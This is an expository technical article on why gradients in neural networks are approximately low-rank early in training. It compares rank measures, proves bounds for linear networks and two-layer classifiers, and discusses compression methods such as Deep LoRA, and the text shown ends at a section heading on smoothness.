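# Low-rank gradients in neural networks: why they arise early in training and what they do to gradient descent

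## The gradient of a weight matrix and how its rank is measured

Each layer of a neural network mainly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. For one weight matrix, these rates form a matrix of the same shape, the gradient matrix G. Early in training, G is often approximately low-rank, meaning that most of its magnitude lies in a few of the hundreds or thousands of possible directions. This matters because a step of plain gradient descent moves the weights only along directions that G contains.

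In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things that "low-rank" can describe: weight matrices, gradients, activations (the outputs of a layer) and adapters (small added matrices trained in place of the full weights). A finding about one may not hold for the others. Whether gradients count as low-rank also depends on how one measures rank and over what period of training.

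### One example gives a rank-one gradient

The simplest standard network, the multilayer perceptron, computes

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W₁x))).

Here x is the input vector, W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last matrix, W_L, holds the output-layer weights, which turn the network's internal features into outputs, such as one score per class.

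The loss compares the outputs with the target. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between them. Gradient descent replaces each weight matrix W by W − ηG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and the learning rate η is a small positive number. Calculating G over a whole data set takes a lot of compute, so practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates the gradient on a random batch of B examples at each step.

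Consider one layer and one example. The layer receives an activation vector a and produces z = Wa. The weight in row i and column j affects only the i-th output, and it does so at the rate a_j. The chain rule therefore gives

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂z_i) · a_j,

a derivation that *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) sets out entry by entry. Write δ for the vector of derivatives ∂L/∂z_i, the error signal at this layer. Then the whole gradient is

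G = δaᵀ,

the outer product of the error signal and the incoming activation. With δ = (2, −1) and a = (3, 0, 1), for instance, the rows of G are (6, 0, 2) and (−3, 0, −1). Each row is a multiple of a and each column a multiple of δ. A non-zero matrix of this kind has rank one. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, and a single example pushes all of them along one pattern.

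The error signal comes from backpropagation, which works from the output towards the input. At the output it starts with the residual, the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, which for squared error is prediction minus target. Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Rank Learning by Design*, give the rule for earlier layers. With gradients laid out as above it reads

δ_l = (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}) ⊙ φ′(z_l),

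where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The residual thus reaches the hidden layers only through the output-layer weights, which is why these weights and the labels have so much influence on the rank.

### The batch size as a first ceiling

For a batch, the gradient is the average of the gradients of its examples:

G = (1/B) Σᵢ δᵢaᵢᵀ = (1/B) ΔAᵀ,

where the columns of Δ are the error signals and the columns of A are the activations. A sum of B rank-one matrices has rank at most B. Gurung and Campbell (2026), in *Bi-Phase Training*, draw the consequence for SGD: the ceiling on the rank of a step rises in proportion to the batch size, until it meets the dimensions of the matrix. A layer of 512 by 512 weights that processes 16 images at a time gets a gradient of rank 16 at most.

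The limit on the gradient's rank is much higher in networks that read sequences. A language model applies the same weights to every token (a word or piece of a word), and each token contributes its own outer product, so *Backward Lens* (2024) puts the limit at the number of tokens. *Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks Backward Propagation and Hessian in Matrix Form* (2017) gives the equivalent result for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. With r examples over t time steps, the rank can be at most rt.

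In practice, the number of tokens in a batch does not limit the gradient's rank. Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023), in *ReLoRA*, trained a language model whose layers pass along vectors of 512 numbers, using batches of about 122,000 tokens. A gradient with 512 rows has rank at most 512, far below the number of tokens. If such a gradient is nonetheless close to low-rank, the cause must be something the examples have in common. The rank of the product ΔAᵀ cannot exceed that of either factor, so the gradient is low-rank if either the error signals or the activations point in only a few directions.

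### Singular values and four ways to count them

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces,

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which the u's are perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the v's. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, stretched by the factor σ₁. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries, so the squared size of the matrix divides cleanly among its directions. Keeping the first r pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squares left out. Balzano and colleagues trace this theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936.

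The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is a poor measure for computed matrices because a tiny perturbation can change it (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*). Rounding error alone can turn a rank of 3 into a rank of 500. Software therefore ignores singular values below a threshold. Baker and colleagues set theirs at the largest singular value times the machine precision, which is about one ten-millionth for 32-bit numbers. This threshold excludes most rounding error but still includes directions a million times weaker than the strongest.

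Two ratios need no threshold:

- stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²
- nuclear rank = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Ipsen and Saibaba analyse the stable rank at length. In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) apply the nuclear rank to gradients and compare it with the stable rank of the incoming activations. If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, both ratios equal r. Otherwise both lie between 1 and the rank, and the stable rank never exceeds the nuclear rank. A long tail of small singular values barely changes the stable rank, because each value is squared before being added. It affects the nuclear rank more, because the values are added before the total is squared.

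A 100-by-100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has rank 100. The squares of the singular values add up to 100 + 99 = 199, and the largest square is 100, so the stable rank is 199/100 = 1.99. The singular values themselves add up to 109, so the nuclear rank is 109²/199, or about 60. The table compares this matrix with another of the same size, whose singular values halve each time (1, ½, ¼ and so on).

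| Measure | One 10 and 99 ones | Halving each time |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 100 |
| Stable rank | 1.99 | 1.33 |
| Nuclear rank | 59.7 | 3.0 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the squared size | 81 | 2 |

The second matrix is clearly approximately low-rank, but whether the first is depends on the measure. Removing its top piece leaves a largest singular value of 1, a tenth of what it was, so by that standard the matrix is close to rank one. But the top piece holds only 100 of the 199 units of squared size, just over half. Two researchers could therefore describe the same gradient as having one dominant direction or about sixty active ones.

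The stable rank can also mislead because it is relative to the largest singular value. Ipsen and Saibaba use the same kind of matrix to show that deleting a column can raise the stable rank. Without the column that contains the 10, it rises from 1.99 to 99. The reverse happens in training, where the stable rank may fall because the weaker directions have shrunk or just because one direction has grown while the others stayed the same.

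### One gradient, the accumulated change and the path

Training takes thousands of steps, and measuring one gradient doesn't show their combined effect. Two other measures do. The first is the rank of the accumulated change, W_t − W₀, which is the current weight matrix minus the starting one. The second is the dimension of the path that training traces when all the network's weights are treated as one long vector, in a space with one axis per weight. This dimension is the rank of a matrix with one row per step, where each row is the displacement from the starting weights at that step.

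The different ways of counting rank give different results on a small task. A single layer with n inputs and n outputs starts from zero weights and learns to copy its input. The training examples are the n vectors e₁ to e_n, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The solution is the identity matrix I.

When the layer is trained on all the examples at once, its gradient is W − I. At the start this is −I, which has n equal singular values and so has full rank by every measure in the table. Yet each step adds a multiple of I, so the weights move in only one dimension, along a straight line.

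If the layer instead sees one example at a time, with a learning rate of 1, the first gradient is −e₁e₁ᵀ, the second is −e₂e₂ᵀ, and so on. Each has rank one. After n steps the updates add up to I, and the path has n dimensions because every step took a new direction. The earlier route leads towards the same matrix, and the total change needed to reach it has rank n on both routes. But on the earlier route each gradient had rank n and the path had only one dimension.

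The accumulated change can also have low rank even when the path has many dimensions. If the steps are e₁e₁ᵀ, e₁e₂ᵀ, e₁e₃ᵀ and so on, they all change weights that feed the same output unit. The path again has n dimensions, but the accumulated change never exceeds rank one.

Real networks trained on small batches behave like the copying layer that sees one example at a time, at least by plain rank. Gurung and Campbell trained a three-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the accumulated change in its second layer. With SGD and batches of 16, the change began at low rank and reached full rank within a few steps. By the end of training, it was nearly full-rank at every batch size they tried. Full rank is a weak finding, though, because rank counts the faintest direction as much as the strongest. Balzano and colleagues plot the singular values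 of the accumulated change in the second-to-last layer of four kinds of network, from a purely linear one to an image transformer, and only a small share of the values changes much. The two results come from different networks and layers, so neither directly tests the other, but they could both be true of the same matrix.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes how a sequence of low-rank updates can accumulate into a high-rank matrix. Lialin and colleagues used this effect deliberately. They gave a language model an adapter of rank 128, trained it, merged it into the main weights and started again with a new one. Three adapters in a row can produce a change of rank up to 384. In a model with 350 million parameters, the singular values of the total change were closer to those of ordinary training than to those of a single adapter. Lialin and colleagues also found that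 a low-rank update approximates ordinary training well over a short stretch but badly over a long one, and they speculate that training is "locally low-rank".

A low-rank gradient guarantees a low-rank step only for plain gradient descent and its close variants, because an optimiser's step is not always a multiple of the gradient. Momentum adds up past gradients, so after t steps the rank of its step is bounded by tB instead of B. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each entry of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, which does not preserve rank. Its first step is roughly proportional to the sign of each entry. For example, a gradient whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½ has rank two, but its signs are plus on and below the diagonal and minus above it, and that pattern has full rank. Gurung and Campbell saw this effect in their small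 network. After a single update, the rank of the change under SGD stayed within the batch-size limit, while the change under Adam had high rank whatever the batch size.

### How far the counts diverge in trained networks

Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, measured two of the counts on the same networks. These were fifteen small transformers, with between 315,000 and 2.2 million parameters, each trained on three arithmetic tasks modulo 97 at once. Each had a different combination of size and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights). When Xu projected the total change onto the main directions of the path, between two and six directions were enough to recover 95% of the finished network's accuracy. But the accumulated change in a typical single matrix needed about half of its possible directions to reach 90% of its squared size. This resembles the straight line of identity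 matrices, in that the path has few dimensions but each of its directions is a matrix of high rank. The number of directions depends on the accuracy required, and two of the fifteen networks needed more than thirty to recover 99% of the accuracy.

Much of the evidence for low-dimensional paths is weaker than this because it consists only of a share of variance. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) reports that 40% to 90% of the variation in its training paths lay in two dimensions. But a random walk can also have a high share of its variance in two dimensions. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed that when a long random walk takes place in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the k-th principal component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component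 therefore accounts for 61%, and the first two together for 76%, which is within the range reported for training paths. Yet the walk takes a new direction at every step, so the rank of its path equals the number of steps.

In Xu's networks, the first direction held 90% to 97% of the squared displacement. Xu measured displacement from the starting point rather than from the average of the path, which raises the first direction's share for a random walk to 8/π², or 81%. Xu's networks therefore exceed the random walk by 9 to 16 percentage points, a smaller gap than it first appears. Xu's more convincing evidence is that a network rebuilt from a few directions still performs its arithmetic task.

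Confusion between the counts is easiest to see in work on language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the accumulated change in each matrix to its top singular component, rescaled that component to the strength of the full change, and recovered 99.17% of the reasoning performance on average. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that "rank-1" changes account for nearly all of the gain. But it flattened each matrix's change at each of 500 steps into a row, stacked the rows, and took the top component of the stack. Its result therefore means that each matrix moves along roughly one line during training, and the direction of that line, folded back into a matrix, may have any rank.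 *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that such training alters only 5% to 30% of the parameters and that the change in almost every matrix is nearly full-rank.

These three findings are compatible, since a matrix can grow along a straight line, have one singular value that matters most for the task, and still have hundreds of others above zero. But each group studied its own training runs, so the results don't show whether all three findings hold in the same run.

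The share of squared size that a few directions hold is also an unreliable guide to how much of the learning they account for. When Xu kept only the 50 strongest directions of the change in every transformer matrix, about 88% of the squared size remained, but accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a single direction per matrix was nearly enough to recover the trained model's performance. These results concern changes accumulated over training, but there is no obvious reason to trust the measure more for gradients.

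"Effective learning dimension", the number of directions that training uses, has no single standard definition. It can mean the rank of one gradient, the rank of the accumulated change or the dimension of the path, and each of these can be measured by the plain rank, by one of the ratios or by a test of performance. For example, *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026), which deals with matrices of second derivatives, defines an effective dimension as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, but also offers the stable rank as an alternative that takes less computation. For the matrix with one 10 and 99 ones, the first measure is 10.9 and the second is 1.99.

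## Linear networks: exact limits on rank and a fixed subspace for learning

A linear network is a multilayer perceptron without the activation function, so its output is a product of matrices applied to the input, f(x) = W_L … W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training is still complicated because the loss depends on a product of matrices that all change at once. Researchers use linear networks because they can prove exact results about the gradients, including an upper bound on the gradient's rank in each layer and a theorem about which directions of a weight matrix take part in learning.

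### The rank bound and a correction to it

Put the training inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the residuals of all the examples as the columns of a matrix E. The activations that reach layer l are then A = W_{l−1} … W₁X. The slope φ′ equals 1 everywhere, so backpropagation only multiplies the residuals by transposed weight matrices, and the error signals at layer l are Δ = (W_L … W_{l+1})ᵀE. Apart from the factor that averages over examples, which doesn't affect rank, the gradient ΔAᵀ becomes

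G_l = (W_L … W_{l+1})ᵀ E Xᵀ (W_{l−1} … W₁)ᵀ.

Since a product's rank cannot exceed that of any factor, the rank of G_l is at most the smallest of

- the rank of the input X,
- the ranks of the earlier weights W₁ to W_{l−1},
- the ranks of the later weights W_{l+1} to W_L,
- the rank of the residual matrix E.

This list does not include the layer's own matrix W_l. Baker and colleagues include it in a bound of the same form, but a small example shows that this is a mistake. Take two layers of size two by two, with W₁ = 0 and W₂ = I, and train the network to copy the inputs e₁ and e₂. Every output is zero, so E = −I, and the gradient for the first layer is W₂ᵀEXᵀ = −I, which has rank 2. The printed bound would limit the rank to 0, because W₁ has rank 0. The mistake is in the step that bounds Δ. By the paper's own backpropagation rule, the error signal reaching layer l has passed only through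 W_L down to W_{l+1}, but the printed list also includes W_l.

The correction matters for low-rank adapters. As Balzano and colleagues describe, an adapter usually starts with one of its two factors set to zero and the other filled with random numbers, so that fine-tuning begins exactly at the pretrained model. If the printed bound were right, the zero factor would have a zero gradient and could never change. In fact, it is the only factor that changes in the first step. The error doesn't affect Baker and colleagues' own experiments, because their random starting matrices have full rank, and G_l can't exceed that rank because it has the same shape as W_l.

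A narrow point anywhere in a linear network therefore limits the rank of the gradients in every layer. The residual matrix has one row per output, so a linear classifier with ten classes has gradients of rank at most ten in every layer throughout training, however wide the layers are. With a single output, every gradient has rank one. Baker and colleagues highlight this limit because it applies to standard image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. The limit is only an upper bound on rank, and it doesn't determine how strong the gradient is in each permitted direction.

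### Tests of the bound, and what activation functions do to it

Baker and colleagues tested the bound on networks trained to reproduce their input, averaging each result over 20 trained models. They first used a three-layer linear network with 128 units per layer, trained on random Gaussian vectors. When they cut the middle layer to 16 units, the rank of the gradients fell throughout the network. The error signals limited the rank in the layers before the narrow layer, because they had passed back through only 16 units, and the activations limited it in the layers after. In another test, every layer kept its 128 units, but the inputs were 16-dimensional vectors embedded in a 128-dimensional space. The rank of the inputs then limited the rank of all the gradients.

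Recurrent networks can exceed such a limit because their gradients add up one term per time step. If a layer of two units limits each term to rank 2, the sum over T steps can still reach rank 2T. Baker and colleagues trained a recurrent network with such a layer, and 128 units in its other layers, to reconstruct sine waves. The gradient rank in the neighbouring layers rose as they carried the error back over more time steps. They used at most 50 steps, which limits the rank to 100, below the full rank of 128. Convolutional networks behave similarly because they apply the same small filter to each patch of an image, so their gradients add up one term per patch. In two standard image classifiers, larger images gave gradients of higher rank.

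Activation functions break the bound in a different way, because they act on each entry of a matrix separately. For example, ReLU turns the rank-one matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into the identity matrix, which has rank two. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a slope α, so α = 0 gives ReLU and α = 1 gives a linear network. Applied to the same matrix, it produces the rows (1, −α) and (−α, 1), whose singular values are 1 + α and 1 − α. The rank is therefore two for every slope below 1 and drops to one only at α = 1, where the function is linear.

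Baker and colleagues saw this pattern in a network with 128 inputs and outputs and a middle layer of two units. ReLU restored part of the rank that the narrow layer removed. Leaky ReLU restored more, even with slopes close to 1, but at a slope of exactly 1, where the network is linear, the rank fell back to the limit. One likely reason ReLU restored less is that a unit that is negative on every example contributes a row of zeros to the gradient, whereas with a leaky slope it can still contribute a nonzero row.

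The linear theory can still be approximately right despite this result, because a mild nonlinearity can restore nearly the full rank of a gradient while leaving almost all of its size in the original few directions. At a slope of 0.99, for example, the small matrix above has singular values of 1.99 and 0.01. Its rank is two, but its stable rank is only 1.00003. Baker and colleagues measured rank but not the sizes of the directions, so their experiment doesn't show how much the restored directions matter. They conclude that the effect of activation functions depends heavily on the data, and that the architecture alone explains only part of it.

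### Why the first gradient has a rank close to that of the target

The bound places no limit on a network whose layers are all as wide as its input and output, if the inputs fill the whole space. It also depends on the rank of the residual, not the target, and the residual normally has full rank at the start because the network's initial outputs do. Yet Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* that a low-rank target does restrict training. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the result and put it to practical use in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*.

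Their network has L layers, each a d-by-d matrix, and learns a target matrix Φ of rank r. The loss is half the sum of the squared entries of W_L … W₁ − Φ. Training on data gives the same loss, up to a constant, if the inputs are whitened (XXᵀ = I), with Φ = YXᵀ. Each weight matrix starts as ε times an orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve the lengths of vectors, so every singular value of the starting weights equals ε.

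For layer l, write Q for the product of the later matrices and P for the product of the earlier ones. The first gradient is

G_l = Qᵀ(QW_lP − Φ)Pᵀ = QᵀQ W_l PPᵀ − QᵀΦPᵀ.

Because the weights are scaled orthogonal matrices, QᵀQ and PPᵀ are both multiples of the identity. The gradient therefore simplifies to

G_l = ε^{2(L−1)} W_l − M, where M = QᵀΦPᵀ.

The matrix M has rank r, because Φ does and the rotations on either side don't change the rank. Its singular values are those of Φ multiplied by ε^{L−1}. The other term has d singular values, all equal to ε^{2L−1}. It is smaller than M by a factor of about ε^L, so it is negligible by comparison when the initialisation is small.

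With d = 30, r = 3, L = 3, ε = 0.1 and a target whose three non-zero singular values equal 1, the first gradient has three singular values of about 0.01 and 27 of at most 0.00001. This gradient normally has full rank, 30, but its three largest singular values account for more than 99.999% of the sum of the squared singular values.

### Why 2r directions take part

It would be natural to expect that a gradient with three strong directions changes three singular directions of the weights. The theorem gives six.

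The starting network maps any input direction v to an output direction. Gradient descent can turn this pair of directions only if the target involves at least one of them. For the pair to stay fixed, v must be perpendicular to the r input directions the target depends on, which gives r conditions. The output direction must also be perpendicular to the target's r output directions, which gives r more conditions on v when mapped back through the network. Up to 2r conditions on a d-dimensional vector leave at least d − 2r dimensions free, which is 24 in the example.

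The two groups of conditions differ because the starting weights are random and unrelated to the target. If the network sent the target's input directions to its output directions from the beginning, the groups would coincide and only r directions would be active. This happens when the target is symmetric and the starting weights are ε times the identity.

A three-dimensional example shows how a rank-one update can alter two singular values. The target is e₁e₁ᵀ, which copies the first coordinate and discards the rest. The network has two layers with ε = 0.1, where W₂ is 0.1 times the identity and W₁ is 0.1 times the matrix that swaps the first two coordinates. The first gradient of W₁ is then almost a multiple of e₁e₁ᵀ. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the upper-left block of W₁ has rows (0.1, 0.099) and (0.099, 0). The singular values of W₁, which all started at 0.1, are now about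 0.16, 0.06 and 0.099. The first has grown to fit the target, the second has shrunk because the initial swap interferes with the update, and the third, for e₃, has barely changed.

### Why the other directions never mix with them

The argument so far covers one step. The proof then shows that the d − 2r idle directions stay idle at every later step, by following one route through all the layers.

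Suppose that at some step layer 1 sends v₁ to ρu₁, layer 2 sends u₁ to ρu₂, and so on up to u_L, where the v's and u's have length one and ρ is the current singular value. Suppose also that the transposed matrices send each vector back in the same way, and that the target ignores both ends, so that Φv₁ = 0 and Φᵀu_L = 0. The effect of the gradient of layer l on its own input vector along this route follows in four stages:

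1. Pᵀ carries the vector back to the input, which gives ρ^{l−1}v₁.
2. Φ contributes nothing there, because Φv₁ = 0.
3. The full network carries v₁ forward to ρ^L u_L.
4. Qᵀ carries u_L back to layer l, which gives ρ^{L−l}u_l.

Multiplied together, the result is ρ^{2L−1}u_l, a multiple of the same vector to which W_l already sends its input. The step changes the singular value and leaves the direction alone:

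ρ_new = ρ(1 − ηρ^{2(L−1)}).

The same calculation works for the transposed gradient. After the step, the assumptions hold again with the new ρ, so they hold throughout training. Since the inputs and outputs of the idle routes are perpendicular to those of the active routes, W_l never maps vectors from one group to the other. In suitable fixed coordinates, each weight matrix is therefore always block-diagonal, with a 2r-by-2r block that learns and a second block equal to ρ times the identity matrix of size d − 2r.

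All 900 entries of a 30-by-30 matrix may change during this process, which hides how simple it is. Only 36 numbers in the block and the single number ρ are free. For this example, the different ways of counting give:

| Quantity, for each weight matrix | Count |
|---|---|
| Plain rank of the first gradient, normally | 30 |
| Directions with more than 99.999% of its squared size | 3 |
| Singular directions that can turn during training | 6 |
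| Singular directions that stay fixed | 24 |
| Most dimensions that the path of the matrix can have | 37 |

Later gradients can have up to six strong directions, because the residual then varies within the whole six-dimensional block.

The theorem does not require small starting weights. In Yaras and colleagues' example, with d = 30, r = 3 and ε = 1, the singular vectors of the 24 idle directions do not change. With ε = 1, the two terms of the first gradient can be of similar size, so the gradient need not be even approximately low-rank. When it is high-rank, most of it only shrinks the idle directions evenly, so learning can still take place in a few directions.

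### The effect of weight decay

Without weight decay, the idle singular values hardly change if they start small. With three layers, ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step reduces them by 0.001%, or about 1% after a thousand steps. The final weights are close to rank 2r only because ε was small. If ε is large, the weights can stay far from low-rank for a long time, even though learning is restricted to the block.

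Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the whole matrix by 1 − ηλ at each step. This can't turn any singular vector, so the fixed subspace survives, and the rule for the idle values becomes

ρ_new = ρ(1 − ηλ − ηρ^{2(L−1)}).

They now fall at least as fast as ε(1 − ηλ)^t. With λ = 0.01 and the same learning rate of 0.1, a starting value of 0.1 drops below 0.0007 within 5,000 steps. So weight decay pushes each matrix towards a rank of at most 2r at any starting scale, provided the learning rate is not too large.

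The result is cleaner for a network with few outputs. If the last matrix has only k rows, the idle routes end in directions that the output-layer weights send to zero, so the gradient along these routes is exactly zero. Yaras and colleagues proved in 2023 that the idle singular values in all layers but the last equal ε(1 − ηλ)^t, so they never change without weight decay. For a linear classifier of width 512 with ten classes, at least 492 directions of each hidden matrix would play no part in learning.

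### Using the fixed subspace to compress training

If only a 2r-by-2r block of each matrix learns, training just the blocks should be enough. *Compressible Dynamics* describes a method for doing this. The method computes the first gradient of W₁, finds the directions that this gradient does not change, and keeps the remaining 2r. The initial weights map these 2r directions through the network to the output. Fixed matrices at the input and output then convert between the d-dimensional data and the small blocks. This setup takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

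For d = 1,000, r = 5 and three layers, this replaces three million trainable numbers with 300. Yaras and colleagues proved that at every step the squared difference between the two networks' output matrices is at most (d − 2r)ε^{2L}. With ε = 0.001, this is about 10⁻¹⁵. In their 2023 experiment on this task, the compressed network reached the solution about ten times sooner. Compression doesn't require knowing the target's exact rank, since any overestimate below d/2 works.

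The method worked less well in matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a low-rank matrix from a fraction of its entries. The gradient depends only on the observed entries, and a low-rank matrix with most of its entries set to zero usually no longer has low rank. With 20% of the entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank 5, the compressed network drifted away from the original late in training and ended with a high error. Yaras and colleagues fixed this by also training the two end matrices, at a hundredth of the learning rate. The compressed network then ended up following the original and converged about five times faster in computing time. It was also three times faster than a randomly initialised network of similar width, so the gain came partly from choosing the right directions, not just from having fewer parameters.

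Kwon, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, compressed further, using matrices whose inner dimension needs to be only r rather than 2r. This was possible because they initialized the outer matrices with the leading singular vectors of an estimate of the target. This fits the explanation for the factor of two, since weights that start near the target's own directions have no unrelated initial mapping to remove. The smaller network trained differently from the large one, converging faster and with lower error, and its training was more than twice as efficient.

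Yaras and colleagues also applied the idea to language models, in a method called Deep LoRA. Deep LoRA gives each weight matrix an adapter with three factors instead of two and compresses it as in matrix completion. On BERT, an older language model, with 1,024 training examples for each of eight language tasks, it scored an average of 0.028 higher than ordinary adapters of rank 8, with gains from 0.004 to 0.090. When they trained on 256 examples of one task, the ordinary adapters used all eight dimensions in every layer, while most Deep LoRA adapters had a rank of four or less and more than half stayed at zero. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because BERT is nonlinear and the training used Adam, so the results support the method more than the theorem.

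### What the proof needs

The theorem guarantees idle directions only if the target's rank is below d/2. At d = 30, a target of rank 15 allows 30 active directions, so none are guaranteed to be idle. A low-rank target with a little noise in every entry also technically has full rank. The idle directions are then only approximately idle, and the matrix-completion experiment shows that such errors can build up over a long run.

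In the proof, the orthogonal initialization makes QᵀQ and PPᵀ multiples of the identity and makes all the singular values of W_l equal. When they are equal, any set of perpendicular directions can serve as singular vectors, so we can choose a set that the gradient does not change. A general random matrix has unequal singular values, which determine its singular vectors, and even a low-rank update will usually change all of these vectors slightly.

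The low rank of the first gradient is less fragile, because the product QᵀΦPᵀ has rank at most r for any Q and P and still dominates if the weights are small. Yaras and colleagues expect their results to extend to any small initialization, and Kwon and colleagues found that their compression also worked from small random weights. Balzano and colleagues go further and argue that wide matrices with Gaussian entries are approximately orthogonal anyway. This is true of matrices with far more columns than rows, or the reverse, but the theorem's matrices are square, and the singular values of a large square Gaussian matrix range from almost zero to twice their root mean square.

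Yaras and colleagues trained a network with 30 inputs and three outputs on 300 random examples without whitening them, and most singular values still stayed the same. Random inputs like these already vary fairly evenly in all directions, so this is a mild test of the whitening assumption. The pattern also held with momentum, as expected, because momentum only adds up matrices that share the same block form. Yaras and colleagues suggest that the result could extend to Adam, but the proof can't carry over directly, because it relies on freely rotating the coordinates and Adam rescales each entry in the original coordinates.

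Linearity is the hardest condition to remove. In a three-layer ReLU network that learns Φ from the inputs e₁ to e_d, the gradient of the middle matrix is

G₂ = [H ⊙ (W₃ᵀE)] φ(W₁)ᵀ,

where H contains a 1 wherever a unit is on and a 0 wherever it is off. With small weights, W₃ᵀE is still close to rank r. But H deletes entries one at a time, which can raise the rank, and the idle routes no longer pass unchanged from layer to layer. In *Compressible Dynamics*, Yaras and colleagues calculated this gradient for d = 1,000 and r = 5, and found five singular values clearly separated from the rest. So the low-rank start appears to survive ReLU, at least in this example. Whether the same directions stay in use is a separate matter, because H changes as units switch on and off during training, and the linear proof has no equivalent of that. Proofs for nonlinear networks have so far needed other restrictions,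 such as two layers and a smooth activation function.

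## A two-layer classifier with smooth activations

The fixed-subspace theorem for linear networks has an approximate counterpart for two-layer networks with a smooth activation, which Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*. Their proof starts from a formula for the first gradient, which explains most of how the output-layer weights and the target affect that gradient's rank.

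The network computes f(X) = W₂φ(W₁X), with d input features, m hidden units and K outputs. In a classifier, K is the number of classes and is usually far smaller than d and m. The loss is squared error, and the columns of Y are the targets for the inputs in X.

### A formula for the first gradient

With E for the residuals, backpropagation gives the gradient of the first layer as

G₁ = [(W₂ᵀE) ⊙ φ′(W₁X)] Xᵀ.

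Suppose that W₁ is small and that φ(0) = 0, as for most common activation functions. The hidden units then produce almost nothing, so the outputs are close to zero and E is close to −Y. If the activation is smooth, its slope also barely changes over the small numbers in W₁X, so every entry of φ′(W₁X) is close to φ′(0). Multiplying entry by entry then amounts to multiplying by one number, and

G₁ ≈ −φ′(0) W₂ᵀYXᵀ.

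Classifiers usually have one-hot labels, so row k of YXᵀ is the sum of the inputs in class k. Each hidden unit's row of G₁ is a sum of these K class sums, weighted by the unit's output weights. Even in a layer with a thousand units, the first step can only change each unit's input weights by a combination of the same K vectors.

The rank of the product is therefore at most the smallest of the ranks of W₂, Y and X. A tighter limit is the smaller of the rank of W₂ and the target rank, which is the rank of YXᵀ. The target rank can be lower than the rank of either Y or X. For example, take the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the product of the two coordinates as the target. Y and X both have full rank, but YXᵀ is zero because neither coordinate alone is correlated with the target. The formula gives a gradient of zero, so the true first gradient consists only of the small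 terms that the approximation leaves out.

### Zero, parallel and redundant outputs

If W₂ = 0, the first gradient of W₁ is exactly zero, whatever the activation function. If training also changes W₂, the first step sets it to about ηφ′(0)YXᵀW₁ᵀ, and the second gradient of W₁ is then approximately

−ηφ′(0)² W₁XYᵀYXᵀ.

This gradient's rank still cannot exceed that of YXᵀ, but the target now appears in it twice. When W₁ is ε times a matrix with orthonormal columns, the gradient's singular values are proportional to the squares of the target's. If the target has singular values 10 and 1, the gradient's are in the ratio 100 to 1. Starting from zero output weights therefore makes the gradient's singular values more uneven than the target's.

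Nearly parallel rows in W₂ have a similar effect without lowering the rank. Suppose two classes have class sums e₁ and e₂, and the two rows of W₂ are unit vectors 10 degrees apart. Apart from the factor φ′(0), the gradient has the same singular values as W₂, 1.41 and 0.12. The gradient has rank two, but 99.2% of its squared Frobenius norm lies in one direction. That direction corresponds to e₁ + e₂, which the two classes share. The weak direction corresponds to e₁ − e₂, which distinguishes them, so the first step does very little to separate the classes.

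Redundant labels lower the rank. If a network has outputs for "cat", "dog" and "cat or dog", the third row of Y is the sum of the first two, so Y has rank two. The rank also drops with one-hot labels if the inputs are centred (their average is zero). The class sums then add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others, and YXᵀ has rank at most K − 1. With two classes, the first gradient therefore has only one strong direction.

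With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the limit of K − 1 holds without centring. The residual is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. The entries of each add up to 1, so the entries of every residual add up to zero.

### Why smoothness matters
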